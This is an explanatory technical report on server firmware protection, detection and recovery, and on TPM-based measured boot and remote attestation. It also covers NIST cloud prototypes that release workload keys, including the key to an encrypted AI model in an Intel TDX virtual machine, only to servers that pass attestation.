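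The flash lock must be on before any code outside the chain of trust for update runs. Otherwise, an attacker could write to the flash directly, much as the researchers did with the early PC. According to the draft, a lock built into hardware may give more assurance than one in firmware.

A signature check cannot stop rollback, in which an attacker installs an old but genuine image to bring back a known flaw. The 2011 and 2014 guidelines only recommended protection against rollback, but the 2017 draft requires it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which the device stores a number in secure memory and runs only firmware whose version number is higher than that number. If version 13 fixes a serious flaw, the manufacturer can raise the stored number to 12, and the device will then refuse version 12 and all earlier versions.

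The draft requires that a device be able to prevent unauthorized rollback, but it allows a separate process for approved rollback because a new version may malfunction. The stored number also has to be safe from tampering. Attackers with physical access may be able to defeat even dedicated hardware, as *Hello Again* (2026) found with the flash-chip counters that Intel and AMD systems use to prevent rollback of stored data.

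Some firmware also needs protection after startup. The draft defines critical platform firmware as the code that protects, checks, restores or updates other firmware, or that guards critical data. If the device copies this code into working memory, ordinary software must not be able to modify it there, unless the code finishes running before that software starts. Software must also not be able to disrupt it in other ways, such as by denying it processor time.

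Designers can isolate this code with a special processor mode, such as System Management Mode on Intel-compatible chips or TrustZone on Arm chips. They can also run it on a separate processor with its own memory. The draft classifies most of a PC's BIOS as non-critical in this sense, so these rules do not necessarily apply to it.

### Why critical data is harder

Critical data survives a power cut and changes how the device behaves. It includes the order in which a server tries its disks at startup, its UEFI Secure Boot settings and a drive's list of damaged sectors. Settings built into the firmware image count as code, and the device protects them as it does the rest of its code.

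Data that can change separately from the firmware needs different treatment because operating systems and administrators must be able to change it. A manufacturer can sign a firmware image before shipping it, but cannot know which disk a customer will want to start from. The draft therefore requires changes to go through the device itself or an interface that its firmware controls. The firmware must check that the new data is well formed, for instance that a value falls within the permitted range.

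A well-formed setting can still be harmful. "Secure Boot: off" is a valid value, and an attacker may be able to submit it through the proper interface. The requirement for an administrator's authorization helps only if the attacker does not have the administrator's credentials. The draft also gives devices the option of authenticating critical data before using it.

A device can detect corrupted data by comparing it with known valid values or verifying its hash. A device that can do neither may use a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if startup does not finish within a set time. The timer would detect a setting that makes the server hang, but probably not a changed boot order that lets the server start normally from an attacker's disk.

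Backups have a similar weakness. The draft lets a device treat its current settings as good if it has restarted successfully with them, but a malicious setting that does not interfere with startup would pass this test and could end up in the backup. Factory defaults are a safer starting point. Every conforming device must be able to return to them and must protect them at least as well as its code.

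A device also must not follow a recovery policy stored in the data it is repairing, because an attacker may have altered the policy too. A fixed search order avoids this problem. In the draft's example, the device tries the last good settings first, then an earlier saved copy, then the company's remote storage, and finally the factory defaults.

### Checking code before it runs

The root of trust for detection must verify the device's code with a signature or hash before anything outside the chain of trust for detection runs. An attack that corrupts the main firmware must not, by itself, defeat this root or alter the information it uses for comparison. Measured boot can also reveal a change, but only once somebody examines the recorded measurements.

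The draft makes an exception for programmable logic chips that cannot support a cryptographic check. They must at least have a hardware mechanism that detects when their configuration fails to load. This would catch accidental damage, but a working configuration written by an attacker would load without an error.

Checks after startup are optional. A server may run for months between restarts, and malware could alter the flash in that time without triggering a check. Researchers have built tools to monitor firmware while the system is running. One, described in *Peacock* (2026), records UEFI firmware activity before and after the operating system starts and uses the TPM to protect the records. A remote verifier checks them and forwards them for analysis. In tests on widely studied UEFI bootkits (malware that runs during startup), the tool helped detect the bootkits' techniques, including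 Secure Boot bypasses. Such a monitor can report an attack, but a device still needs a root of trust for recovery to repair the damage.

### Restoring a good copy

A device can keep a recovery image locally or download one. Local recovery is usually faster and works without a network, but many devices lack the storage for a full second copy. The draft accepts either method and recommends supporting both. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* describes a compromise in which the device stores a limited version of the firmware that can do little more than start an update to restore full operation.

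The device must verify the signature on a downloaded image before installing it. It must also protect any local backup from unauthorized changes and update it only through the authenticated update mechanism or a secure local update. These rules address the infected backups that NIST warned about in 2014.

A device that blocks rollback during normal updates may still have an old, vulnerable version in its recovery storage. An attacker could deliberately damage the current firmware, wait for the device to restore the old version, and exploit the known flaw. The draft says only that recovery "should" guard against this. It suggests recovering in stages, with the device first returning to a working state and then installing a recent version. A buyer worried about deliberate attacks has good reason to make this recommendation a contract requirement.

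Recovery can be fully automatic, start automatically and then wait for a person, or start only when a person asks. Automatic recovery suits data centers, where an attack might damage thousands of machines at once. A manual process gives administrators time to investigate and save evidence that the repair would otherwise overwrite. Devices should therefore keep the attacked firmware image where practical.

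Automatic recovery can also put a device into an endless cycle of attack and repair. This happens if an administrator's policy always restores the same vulnerable firmware version, because the attacker can break in again each time.

Logs and notifications would expose such a cycle, but the draft requires neither. A device may recover without notifying anyone, so it could meet every "shall" in the draft while the people responsible for the server remain unaware of an attack. If a device keeps a log, the draft recommends protecting the log's integrity and restricting access to it, since attackers can also learn from the entries.

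### Protected, recoverable or resilient

The draft defines three levels for a complete platform. A platform's level depends on its critical platform devices, which are the devices it needs to restore basic operation and then full function.

- **Protected:** Every critical device meets the requirements for roots of trust and protection. The platform may not be able to repair itself.
- **Recoverable:** Every critical device meets the requirements for roots of trust, detection and recovery. It may lack some of the protections against unauthorized changes.
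- **Resilient:** Every critical device meets all the requirements.

A recoverable platform might let an attacker overwrite its firmware, which a protected platform is meant to prevent, and then repair the damage at the next restart. It still needs a root of trust for update, because the device has to authenticate the recovery image.

A server reaches a level only if every critical device in it does, so the label's meaning depends on which devices count as critical. The draft gives examples but leaves vendors to consider which other devices belong in scope. A buyer who sees the word "resilient" should therefore ask for the vendor's list.

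### One corrupted server from start to finish

In a hypothetical server, a separate root-of-trust chip performs all three functions. The server's boot flash holds version 14 of the UEFI firmware, and a protected area holds version 12 as a backup. The chip's rollback number is 11, so it accepts version 12 and later.

An attacker who controls the operating system finds a flaw in version 14, uses it to get past the flash lock and inserts a malicious module into the image. The attacker also changes the boot order. The server does not detect the changes at first because it does not check its flash while running.

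Three weeks later, an administrator restarts the server. The chip holds the host processor in reset so that it cannot fetch instructions. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of flaws in root-of-trust firmware, describes the usual job of a platform root of trust as verifying the firmware of other components before releasing them. The chip hashes the image in the boot flash and finds that the signature no longer matches.

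To recover, the chip tries the local backup image first because this does not need a network connection. Version 12 has a valid signature and is above the rollback number, so the chip accepts it. Before overwriting the boot flash, it copies the altered image to a separate storage area for later analysis. It then writes version 12 to the boot flash and verifies the result.

The boot order also fails its check. The chip first restores the factory settings, then the last good settings from before the attack, and releases the processor. The server starts normally. Its log might contain an entry like this one:

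| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:12, during restart |
| Problem | Invalid signature on boot image; unexpected boot order |
| Evidence | Hash and saved copy of the altered version 14 |
| Action | Restored version 12 and the last good settings |
| Authorization | Automatic, under the administrator's recovery policy |
| Notification | Sent to the administrator at 03:14 |

The server is working again, but if version 12 has the same flaw as version 14, the attacker can repeat the attack. The administrator therefore authorizes an update to version 15, which fixes the flaw, and the chip verifies the signature before installing it. The administrator also replaces the backup with version 15 and raises the rollback number to 14, so the attacker can no longer bring back a vulnerable version by damaging the firmware.

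Without a root of trust for detection, the chip would have let the processor start without first checking the image. The malicious module would have run at every start, and the good backup would have stayed unused unless an administrator became suspicious and forced a recovery. The server would probably have seemed to work normally, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden would try not to disrupt it.

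Without a root of trust for recovery, the chip would have detected the altered image and blocked it from running, but the server would have stayed off until a technician reprogrammed the flash. An attacker who only wanted to cause an outage would have succeeded. Doing the same to thousands of servers could take a data center out of service for a long time.

Without a root of trust for update, the attacker would not have needed the flaw in version 14, because the server would have had no trusted way to tell a genuine update from a forged one. The chip might still have found the malware at the next restart and restored the backup, but the attacker could then have written the malware again. The backup would also have been at risk, because nothing could have authenticated a new image before it replaced the old one. Nor could the server have distinguished the manufacturer's fix, version 15, from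 malware with the same name.

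## How can a server prove which firmware it started with?

A server can prove which firmware it started with by recording a hash of each component before running it, then having its TPM sign the record for a remote verifier. The TPM combines the hashes in a register that software cannot simply overwrite. The verifier compares the signed result with the reference values for approved firmware.

*BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011), the draft of SP 800-155, describes this process for desktops and laptops. Servers work in much the same way. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues set up the process on the servers of a NIST test network for 5G mobile service, as described in *Using Hardware-Enabled Security to Ensure 5G System Platform Integrity* (2026).

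### Who takes the measurements

The SP 800-155 draft divides the work among three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement takes the first hash, the root of trust for storage keeps a tamper-evident summary of all the hashes, and the root of trust for reporting produces the signed report. A TPM can serve as the roots for storage and reporting, but the root for measurement has to be elsewhere because a TPM does not inspect firmware.

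In NIST's 5G lab, the chain of trust starts in the host processor, and the TPM stores the hash of each module. Regenscheid and Scarfone want the first measurement taken very soon after power-on, because any code that runs earlier could interfere with it. Their draft therefore requires manufacturers to tell buyers how early measurement begins, and whether hardware or only software protects the stored hashes and the signing key.

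In the strongest designs, the reports stay reliable no matter what an attacker has written to the boot flash, and even an attacker who has read everything that was ever in ordinary memory can't forge one. According to the draft, a TPM combined with an unchangeable first block of boot code can provide both protections. A design that keeps the signing key in System Management Mode memory provides neither.

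### The extend operation

A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record startup. It can only ask the TPM to extend a register:

**new register = H(old register || measurement)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The measurement is itself the hash of a component. When startup begins, the register holds a known fixed value, often all zeros.

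Suppose a server measures three components into one register, and each component measures the next. The four-character hashes below are made up (a SHA-256 hash has 64 characters). Before the second start, an attacker adds malware to the storage driver.

| Component | Measurement, clean start | Register, clean start | Measurement, altered driver | Register, altered driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial value | – | 0000 | – | 0000 |
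| Core firmware | 7c1e | a93b | 7c1e | a93b |
| Storage driver | 52f0 | 1d66 | 9ab3 | 4e18 |
| Bootloader | e804 | c27f | e804 | 70d5 |

In the clean start, the TPM first calculates H(0000 || 7c1e) = a93b. The driver's measurement then gives H(a93b || 52f0) = 1d66, and the bootloader's gives H(1d66 || e804) = c27f.

With the altered driver, the second calculation becomes H(a93b || 9ab3) = 4e18. The bootloader is unchanged, so its measurement is still e804. But the TPM now combines that measurement with 4e18 instead of 1d66, and the final value is 70d5.

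By the time the malware runs, its measurement is already in the register. To hide it, the malware would have to find a value x for which H(4e18 || x) = 1d66. With four-character hashes it could try all 65,536 possibilities, but with SHA-256 the search is infeasible. Sending the three clean measurements again would not help, because the calculation would start from 4e18 instead of 0000. A restart resets the register, but the core firmware then measures the driver again before the malware can run.

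The malware can still falsify later measurements. The altered driver could load a malicious bootloader and send the TPM e804, the measurement of the genuine one. The final value would still be 70d5, so the verifier would know something was wrong. But the verifier should not rely on any measurement taken after the first bad one.

Sleep must not erase the record either, so under the draft a machine that wakes restores its saved register values instead of starting from the initial ones.

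### Separate registers and the event log

A single register for all measurements would be hard to interpret, so the SP 800-155 draft requires one register for firmware code and another for settings. It also recommends a third for private data such as serial numbers. It leaves out values that change by themselves, such as clock readings, because they would make the register values different at every start.

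A TPM has more registers than this. The table below draws on Intel documentation and on TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to a widely used open-source version of UEFI.

| Register | Main contents |
|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Boot firmware code |
| PCR 1 | Settings that do not affect boot security |
| PCR 4 | The bootloader and attempts to start it |
| PCR 5 | The disk's partition layout and the firmware's handover to the operating system |
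| PCR 7 | UEFI Secure Boot keys and lists, and other security settings |

Each register holds only a summary, so the firmware also keeps an event log in ordinary memory. The log has an entry for each measurement, giving the register, the hash and the type of component. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for an open-source networking program, reproduces the log from one Intel machine running Ubuntu, with 136 entries whose hashes went into the TPM's registers.

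The draft suggests logging whether the main firmware image or the backup ran, which could show an administrator that a server had recovered from corruption. It also suggests adding a marker to the log just before the firmware hands control to the operating system, so that a verifier can tell which entries came earlier.

Malware can edit the log, but the verifier can detect this by checking the log against the registers. This check cannot detect changes to entries that never went into a register, such as three informational ones at the top of strongSwan's example, so a verifier should not base a decision on them.

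### From nonce to verdict

A check based on the draft's design has seven steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a new nonce.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM.
3. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. This signed statement is called a quote.
4. The software returns the quote and the event log.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the signing key and the nonce.
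6. The verifier replays the log. Starting from the initial value, it applies the extend formula to each entry in order and compares the result with the register value in the quote.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values.

If the server with the altered driver returns an accurate log, the replay gives 70d5. This matches the quote, so the log is a complete record of what the TPM received. The second entry, 9ab3, is not among the reference values, so the verifier can identify the driver as the problem.

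If the malware changes that entry to 52f0, every entry looks correct, but replaying the log gives c27f. The quote contains 70d5, so the verifier knows that the log is false, though not which component changed. The malware could also block the reply, so a verifier should count a missing reply as a failure.

The software that carries the quote to the verifier does not need to be trustworthy. Regenscheid and Scarfone point out that a signature applied at the root of trust for reporting prevents compromised software from falsifying the measurements in transit.

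Operators can then use the verifier's result to decide whether to give the server network access or send a technician to it. In NIST's cloud prototypes, the result also affects which servers may run a workload or receive the workload's keys.

### Tying the signing key to a genuine TPM

An attacker could create a key in ordinary software and use it to sign a quote containing the expected register values. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the signing key is inside a genuine TPM.

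That evidence begins with the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM. The TPM's manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The private half stays inside the TPM, which uses it for decryption. To sign quotes, the TPM creates a separate attestation key.

A certificate authority can use a challenge to confirm that the two keys are in the same TPM. It checks the endorsement key's certificate, then encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it. It also ties the secret to the attestation key to be certified, and the TPM releases the secret only if it holds that attestation key. If the server returns the right secret, the authority can issue a certificate for the attestation key.

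The TPM also restricts the attestation key to signing quotes that the TPM itself has produced. Otherwise, malware could write a false quote and have a genuine TPM sign it.

Network equipment can use the same approach. IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019) adds a device identity certificate, in which the manufacturer states the device's origin. The TPM uses separate keys for that identity and for quotes. The final version, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, December 2024), is an informational document, not an internet standard. The switches in an AI data center could follow it if they have TPMs or equivalent hardware.

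A quote from a genuine TPM may still come from the wrong machine. A dishonest operator could forward the verifier's nonce to a clean server and return that server's quote, and the signature, nonce and log would all pass the verifier's checks. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that writes the TPM specifications, treats this as a separate problem. Its *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) refers readers to platform certificates, which describe the hardware in a particular machine. Buyers can also use these certificates to look for changes made before delivery.

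The signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the TPM is in use. Someone with a large quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that TPMs commonly use, and so forge quotes. In August 2026 the TCG set out what a TPM needs to be ready for this. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that such a TPM must implement version 1.07 of the TCG's TPM profile for PCs. Operators buying servers now could ask for this, since they may keep the servers for years.

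### Who supplies the reference values

The SP 800-155 draft calls reference values "golden measurements". The computer's manufacturer, a reseller or a software vendor supplies the values for firmware code, with a certificate to show their origin. Administrators can record the values for settings when they first set up a machine.

The IETF's 2019 workflow requires reference values from the software's author. Administrators could instead record the code measurements from a new machine, but if somebody had already tampered with it, the malicious firmware would become the standard for later checks.

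Expected measurements are usually listed in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest (RIM). The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines the file formats and where a PC stores the files. The NSA's *TCG PC Client RIM* explains that manufacturers, system integrators and resellers can all contribute measurements. This matters for servers because a reseller may add a network card or update the firmware after the server leaves the factory.

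In 2011, reference values were scarce and hard to use. Regenscheid and Scarfone reported that computers of the same make and model produced different measurements, even for firmware code that should not have varied. Without reference values from the manufacturer, an administrator had trouble telling a harmless difference from an attack.

The division into registers has since made part of this easier. Intel's documentation describes PCR 0 as identical on all machines with the same BIOS version, although Intel Boot Guard, where present, adds measurements of its own configuration. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* provides reference values for each software and firmware release, but only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. An operator that wants to check the remaining registers has to work out its own reference values. Measurements from the accelerators themselves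 are separate from those in these registers.

### How the combinations multiply

Suppose an operator approves four versions of a server's boot firmware, three versions of the network card's expansion firmware, three of the storage controller's and two of the bootloader. The server also has five security settings that may be on or off. The number of legitimate combinations is:

- **Code:** 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72
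- **Settings:** 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32
- **Code and settings together:** 72 × 32 = 2,304

The number of reference values the operator needs depends on how the server records its measurements.

| Method | Reference values | Added by one new boot firmware version |
|---|---|---|
| One register for everything | 2,304 | 576 |
| One register for code and one for settings | 72 + 32 = 104 | 18 |
| Event log with each code component listed, and one hash for all settings | 12 + 32 = 44 | 1 |
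| Event log with each component and setting listed | 12 + 10 = 22 | 1 |

The first two methods also work only if the components always load in the same order, because a different order changes the final register value. A verifier with a log can still look up each entry if the order changes.

The SP 800-155 draft requires only that an administrator can tell that some setting has changed. It recommends, but does not require, making the settings themselves available, so the administrator may not be able to see which one changed.

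Another way to shorten the list is to check who signed a component instead of which version it is. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells firmware developers to record in PCR 7 the authority that UEFI Secure Boot used to approve a component. That record can stay the same when the same authority signs a new version. But it also stays the same if an attacker installs an older signed version with a known flaw, so the exact hash is a better check where rollback is a concern.

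### What happens after an update

A legitimate firmware update changes the measurement, just as an attack does. If an operator updates 2,000 servers before the verifier has the new reference value, all 2,000 will fail the next check. The operator therefore needs the manufacturer's signed reference values before the rollout starts, and has to accept both the old and new versions until it ends.

Afterward, the operator should remove the old value from the list. Otherwise, an attacker can return a server to the old firmware and the server will still pass. The IR 8320 draft (Bartock et al.) presents a central list as an advantage here because administrators can withdraw approval for an old version across the whole data center at once.

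Some updates change a register without changing the firmware. For example, adding a bootloader to UEFI Secure Boot's forbidden list changes the value of PCR 7 at the next start.

Mismatches can also come from random faults in flash memory. The SP 800-155 draft warns that very large installations may see unexpected measurements from such faults every week or even every day. It lets verifiers compare the firmware's actual contents with a good copy to estimate whether a fault is the likely explanation, but does not require this. Large data centers need a method like this, since staff who see harmless mismatches every week may start to dismiss all mismatches.

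### Why NIST never finished SP 800-155

NIST retired the draft on October 25, 2024, and has not publicly explained why in full. Its notice says only that the technical guidelines went to the TCG for use in an industry specification.

Wilkins, of the firmware company Phoenix Technologies, says in the UEFI Forum talk *Firmware Integrity Measurements and Attestation* that the guidelines were not widely accepted or implemented "for various reasons". NIST then began working with the TCG on specifications that the industry could accept. Amy Nelson of Dell, who chaired the TCG's PC group, said in a 2021 TCG announcement that manufacturers had struggled to see how the group's existing specifications fitted together.

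The draft may also have been too general to build from. TianoCore's *Overview* notes that the draft gives requirements without implementation details. Firms needed to agree on what each register contains and how to format logs and reference values. TCG specifications covered all of this by the time NIST retired the draft, so a final version would have added little.

The most direct successor to SP 800-155 was the *PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement* specification, which the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) published in May 2021. According to an earlier review draft, its purpose was to set requirements for PCs that comply with SP 800-155. In January 2026 the TCG replaced it with *Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs*, which also covers servers and their components. The TCG says the new specification covers the certificates and reference values that suppliers must provide,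 but not the tools for checking them.

The 2026 specification is therefore more useful to a server buyer than NIST's draft. The buyer can require by contract that each machine come with a platform certificate and signed reference values, and can then choose its own verifier.

### What a correct quote does not show

A correct quote does not show that the approved firmware is safe. According to the SP 800-155 draft's glossary, a golden measurement identifies firmware but does not indicate whether it is malicious. If a manufacturer unknowingly released firmware containing a flaw or malware, its servers' measurements would still match the reference value, because the manufacturer would have calculated that value from the same image.

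A quote also doesn't show that the server is still in the state it started in, because even a fresh quote repeats the boot measurements. Some systems therefore continue measuring after startup. *TPM-Based Continuous Remote Attestation and Integrity Verification for 5G VNFs on Kubernetes* (2025) describes one for the servers at the core of a 5G network. A Linux feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes programs and important files as they load, and an open-source tool called Keylime repeatedly checks the results and raises an alert if it finds anything unexpected. This can detect a new malicious program on disk, but it may miss an attacker who changes a program already in memory, because no new file loads.

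Some processors can also start a new chain of trust without a restart. The processor returns to a known state and runs a small measuring program, which can hash the boot firmware even weeks after the machine started. Regenscheid and Scarfone note that this could reveal corruption that the boot measurements missed. But the hash may not show which firmware ran at the last start or which will run at the next one.

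The third gap is unmeasured devices. NSA's *Firmware Validation for a PC* lists what UEFI normally records: its own modules and settings, the firmware and settings of expansion components, and the bootloader. The host measures the expansion firmware it loads from a network card, but not the firmware that runs on the card's own processor.

To include that code, the host has to request measurements from the card, which it can do with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for a device to identify itself and report its measurements. TianoCore's checklist tells developers to record the results for devices that support SPDM, but whether a server does so depends on its firmware and the device.

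The record can also omit the BMC's firmware, so a server could produce a correct quote while an attacker controlled its BMC. The same applies to an AI accelerator's internal firmware, unless the accelerator reports its own measurements and the verifier checks them.

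## How do NIST's cloud prototypes use that proof to place work and release keys?

In NIST's cloud prototypes, only a server that passes attestation can run sensitive work and receive the keys that decrypt it. NIST built these systems with companies such as Intel, IBM and Red Hat, as examples for other organizations to copy. The newest prototype, described in a draft from May 2026, releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after a protected virtual machine passes attestation. This prototype attests the processor's protected environment but no AI accelerator.

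The work goes back to NIST's *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, published in December 2015 as IR 7904. That prototype controlled where virtual machines could run. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called a hypervisor can run many of them on one physical server. Later prototypes also covered other kinds of workload (an application and the data it uses) and the release of keys.

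| Publication | What the server has to show | What the result controls |
|---|---|---|
| IR 7904 (2015) | Approved firmware and hypervisor, and a location tag | Where virtual machines may run |
| IR 8320A (2021) | Approved firmware and operating system, and a tag | Where applications may start |
| IR 8320B (2022) | The same | Keys to encrypted applications, and their passwords |
| SP 1800-19 (2022) | Approved platform and a tag | Keys to workloads in two linked clouds |
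| IR 8320E (draft, 2026) | A genuine Intel TEE | The key to an AI model |

Bartock's *Hardware-Enabled Security for Container Platforms* (2023) also lists IR 8320C, which covers managing and protecting machine identities, the keys and certificates that machines use to identify themselves.

### Which servers may run sensitive work

Cloud software normally places a workload on any server with enough room. That can put two rival companies' programs on one machine, or move a program to a country with different data laws. IR 8320A addresses both problems with trusted compute pools, which are groups of servers that have passed attestation and carry labels for particular security policies. The operator keeps sensitive work inside the pool and runs everything else on the remaining servers.

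The prototype runs applications in containers, which package each application with the files it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, chooses a server for each container. In NIST's lab, two servers with Intel Xeon processors ran the containers, and three small desktop computers handled scheduling, management and attestation.

When a server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) begins the measurements in the processor's microcode, and the TPM stores them. The server sends a quote to an attestation service, which checks it and reports the result to a management server. Kubernetes uses an add-on to read these results and launches sensitive containers only on servers that passed. The attestation service repeats the check regularly, for example every five minutes.

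A failed check stops new sensitive containers from starting on that server. Bartock and colleagues acknowledge that this "will not prevent attacks from succeeding", though it should reveal unauthorized changes sooner. Even frequent checks can miss malware that arrives after startup, because each quote repeats the measurements taken at boot.

Containers that are already running need a separate rule. In IR 8320B, Bartock and colleagues describe a policy with two modes. If a server fails its check, "inform" mode logs the failure and leaves the containers running, while "enforce" mode removes the containers from the server and the server from the cluster. An operator who expects attacks would want "enforce", but one missing reference value after a firmware update could then take many healthy servers out of service.

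In IR 8320A, the management system gets its reference values by measuring the servers when they are believed to be clean. The operator doesn't have to collect values from manufacturers, but this method cannot detect tampering that happened before setup.

The prototype can also repair a server that fails. An administrator can use a web console to switch the server off, replace its BIOS or BMC firmware, or reinstall its operating system. These repairs go through the BMC, so an attacker who controls the BMC might interfere with them.

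### What a location tag records

A server can pass every firmware check and still be in the wrong country, so the prototypes add an asset tag, which is a set of names and values that an administrator assigns to a server. The tag may contain a location, a type of customer, or the regulations that apply.

To create a tag in the IR 8320A prototype, an administrator selects servers, enters a name and a value such as "country" and "USA", and deploys the tag. The system writes it into the TPM's non-volatile memory. At each start, the server extends a TPM register with the stored tag, so the quote covers the tag as well as the firmware. In one version of the 2015 prototype, the server first started over the network from a provisioning image, which wrote the tag before the normal hypervisor ran.

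The scheduler can then apply rules to the tags. In one example from IR 7904, a virtual machine could move only between trusted servers whose tags gave the country as USA and the state as Maryland. An administrator who tried to move it elsewhere got an error message. Another version of the prototype looked for a server that met the rules and, if it found none, left the virtual machine where it was.

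The location check compares the tag's current value with the value recorded when the administrator set up the tag, and passes as long as the two match. The prototype does not measure where the server is. It uses no satellite receiver or signal timing, and NIST describes the root of trust as "seeded by the organization".

The signature shows that a particular server holds a particular tag, but nothing in the process checks whether the tag is correct. Suppose an administrator in Maryland tags a server "USA, MD" and the company later ships it to another country. The TPM travels with the server and the tag doesn't change, so the server still passes as a machine in Maryland. The process wouldn't catch a typing error in the tag either.

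The tags still help with the problem NIST set out to solve, which was cloud software unintentionally moving work across borders. If the provider is honest and labels its servers correctly, the scheduler has a reliable record to follow. Malware that edits the provider's inventory database would not change the copy in the TPM. But an authority trying to locate exported chips would need a method that measures location, because the party it is checking could write the tags.

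### Keys for servers that pass

A placement rule protects a workload only if the scheduler follows it, and in a public cloud the provider runs the scheduler. A customer can reduce this reliance on the provider by encrypting the workload and withholding the key until a server has passed attestation. If the scheduler then places the workload on a server that has not passed, that server cannot decrypt it.

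IR 8320B does this for containers. The customer encrypts the container image (the file from which containers start) and stores it in a registry. A server that downloads the image requests the key through the attestation service. A key broker checks the attestation report and releases the key only if the server's measurements are acceptable and its tag gives an allowed location.

NIST and its partners had to modify existing software to make this work, including the tool that encrypts the images and the program that runs the containers. They also required containers in a protected part of the cluster to come from one section of the registry that held only encrypted images. Without this rule, a user could bypass the key check by running an unencrypted copy of an image.

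The cluster that ran the protected work consisted mostly of virtual machines on one host. NIST added a single physical server with TXT and a TPM to give the policies a hardware root of trust. This setup was enough to show the messages passing between the parts, but it gives little idea of how the system would behave with thousands of servers restarting and requesting keys.

*Trusted Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), published as NIST SP 1800-19, tested the same idea across two clouds, one in NIST's lab and one supplied by IBM. VMware, Dell EMC, Intel and three security companies also took part. The tags marked servers for work subject to particular rules, such as those for payment cards or health records.

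In the most direct demonstration, the team started with an encrypted workload on a trusted, tagged server, where it could decrypt its data. After they moved it to a server with no tags, it still ran but could not decrypt its data. It could decrypt the data again once they moved it back to a trusted server with the right tag.

Bartock and colleagues describe their analysis as "neither a comprehensive test of all security components nor a red-team exercise". The untagged server was an ordinary machine, and nobody tried to forge a tag or steal a key, so the result shows that the policy works when every part behaves as designed.

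One of the project's aims was for the customer, rather than the cloud provider, to control the keys. Two of the four key servers ran in NIST's lab, but the other two ran in IBM's cloud. Having key servers at both sites makes it easier to keep working if one site fails. A customer that distrusts its provider should check what someone who controls the provider's machines could learn from the key servers there.

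Tying keys to attestation also creates a new way for workloads to stop running. In one SP 1800-19 scenario, a second site takes over when the first fails, and it can decrypt the workloads only because its servers have the right tags and pass attestation. If an administrator forgets to tag the backup servers, the customer may discover the mistake during the outage.

### Passwords, and what remains exposed

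Many applications also need a password or key to open a database. Kubernetes can store these secrets, but according to IR 8320B, anyone with access to the same part of the cluster can read them, including cloud administrators. The prototype instead gives each container a short-lived identity, a signed statement of which image it runs, which cluster it is in and where its server is. A signing service on each server issues the statement and uses the TPM to protect its private key. A separate store checks the statement against its policy before releasing the secret.

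The location in that statement comes from the asset tag, so a mislabeled server can get access to data that the policy restricts to another country.

The protection has a larger gap after the key or password arrives. In IR 8320B, the broker releases the key to the cloud provider and to the software that runs the containers. The server then decrypts the image and runs the application in ordinary memory. An administrator with full control of the server could wait for it to pass attestation and then copy the data. Encryption protects the image in storage, but the provider can still access it during use, which TEEs are meant to prevent.

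### An encrypted AI model on Microsoft Azure

The prototype in IR 8320E moves the workload into a trusted execution environment (TEE). Bartock and colleagues encrypt an AI model, decrypt it inside a protected virtual machine on Microsoft Azure, and use the model to assess sample health data. NIST and Intel released the report as a draft on May 29, 2026, and took comments until July 13.

The virtual machine uses Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a processor feature that encrypts the machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor. The provider's software can start or stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read its contents. TDX protects the whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so malware in that operating system would be inside the protected area.

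Four parties take part in the key release. The workload holds the encrypted model and needs the key. Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by Intel, is the verifier. A key broker, also Intel software, is the relying party, and a key manager stores the key to the model. The process runs as follows:

1. The workload creates a pair of RSA keys, one public and one private. It keeps the private key.
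2. The workload obtains a quote from TDX and sends it to Intel Trust Authority together with the public key.
3. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns an attestation token, a statement of the result that also contains the workload's public key.
4. The workload sends the token to the key broker and asks for the model key.
5. The broker compares the values in the token with the reference values in its own key-release policy. If they match, it asks the key manager for the key.
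6. The key manager applies a second, independent policy. If that policy also allows the release, it gives the model key to the broker.
7. The broker encrypts, or "wraps", the model key and sends it to the workload.
8. The workload unwraps the key and decrypts the model.

The wrapping in step 7 has two layers. The broker creates a temporary key for the AES cipher, called the symmetric wrapping key, and sends two encrypted values:

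**wrapped model key = AES(wrapping key, model key)**

**wrapped wrapping key = RSA(workload's public key, wrapping key)**

The workload uses its private RSA key to recover the wrapping key, then uses the wrapping key to recover the model key. The model key should never leave the protected virtual machine unencrypted.

Because the token includes the public key, stealing the token is not enough to read the broker's reply. If an attacker copies the token on its way to the broker and submits it from another machine, the broker may accept it. But the reply will be encrypted for the original workload, and the attacker does not have the private key needed to decrypt it.

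The two policies divide control over key release. A company could have its cloud team run the broker and its security team run the key manager. Anyone who weakened the broker's policy would then still have to satisfy the key manager's policy.

### What the demonstration left untested

The draft includes the output of a complete run. The workload obtained a token and a wrapped key, decrypted the model, and ran it on eight values for one sample patient, including age 37, a blood glucose level of 128 and a body mass index of 36.5. The model returned "high-risk": 1. The workload then cleared the decrypted model from memory.

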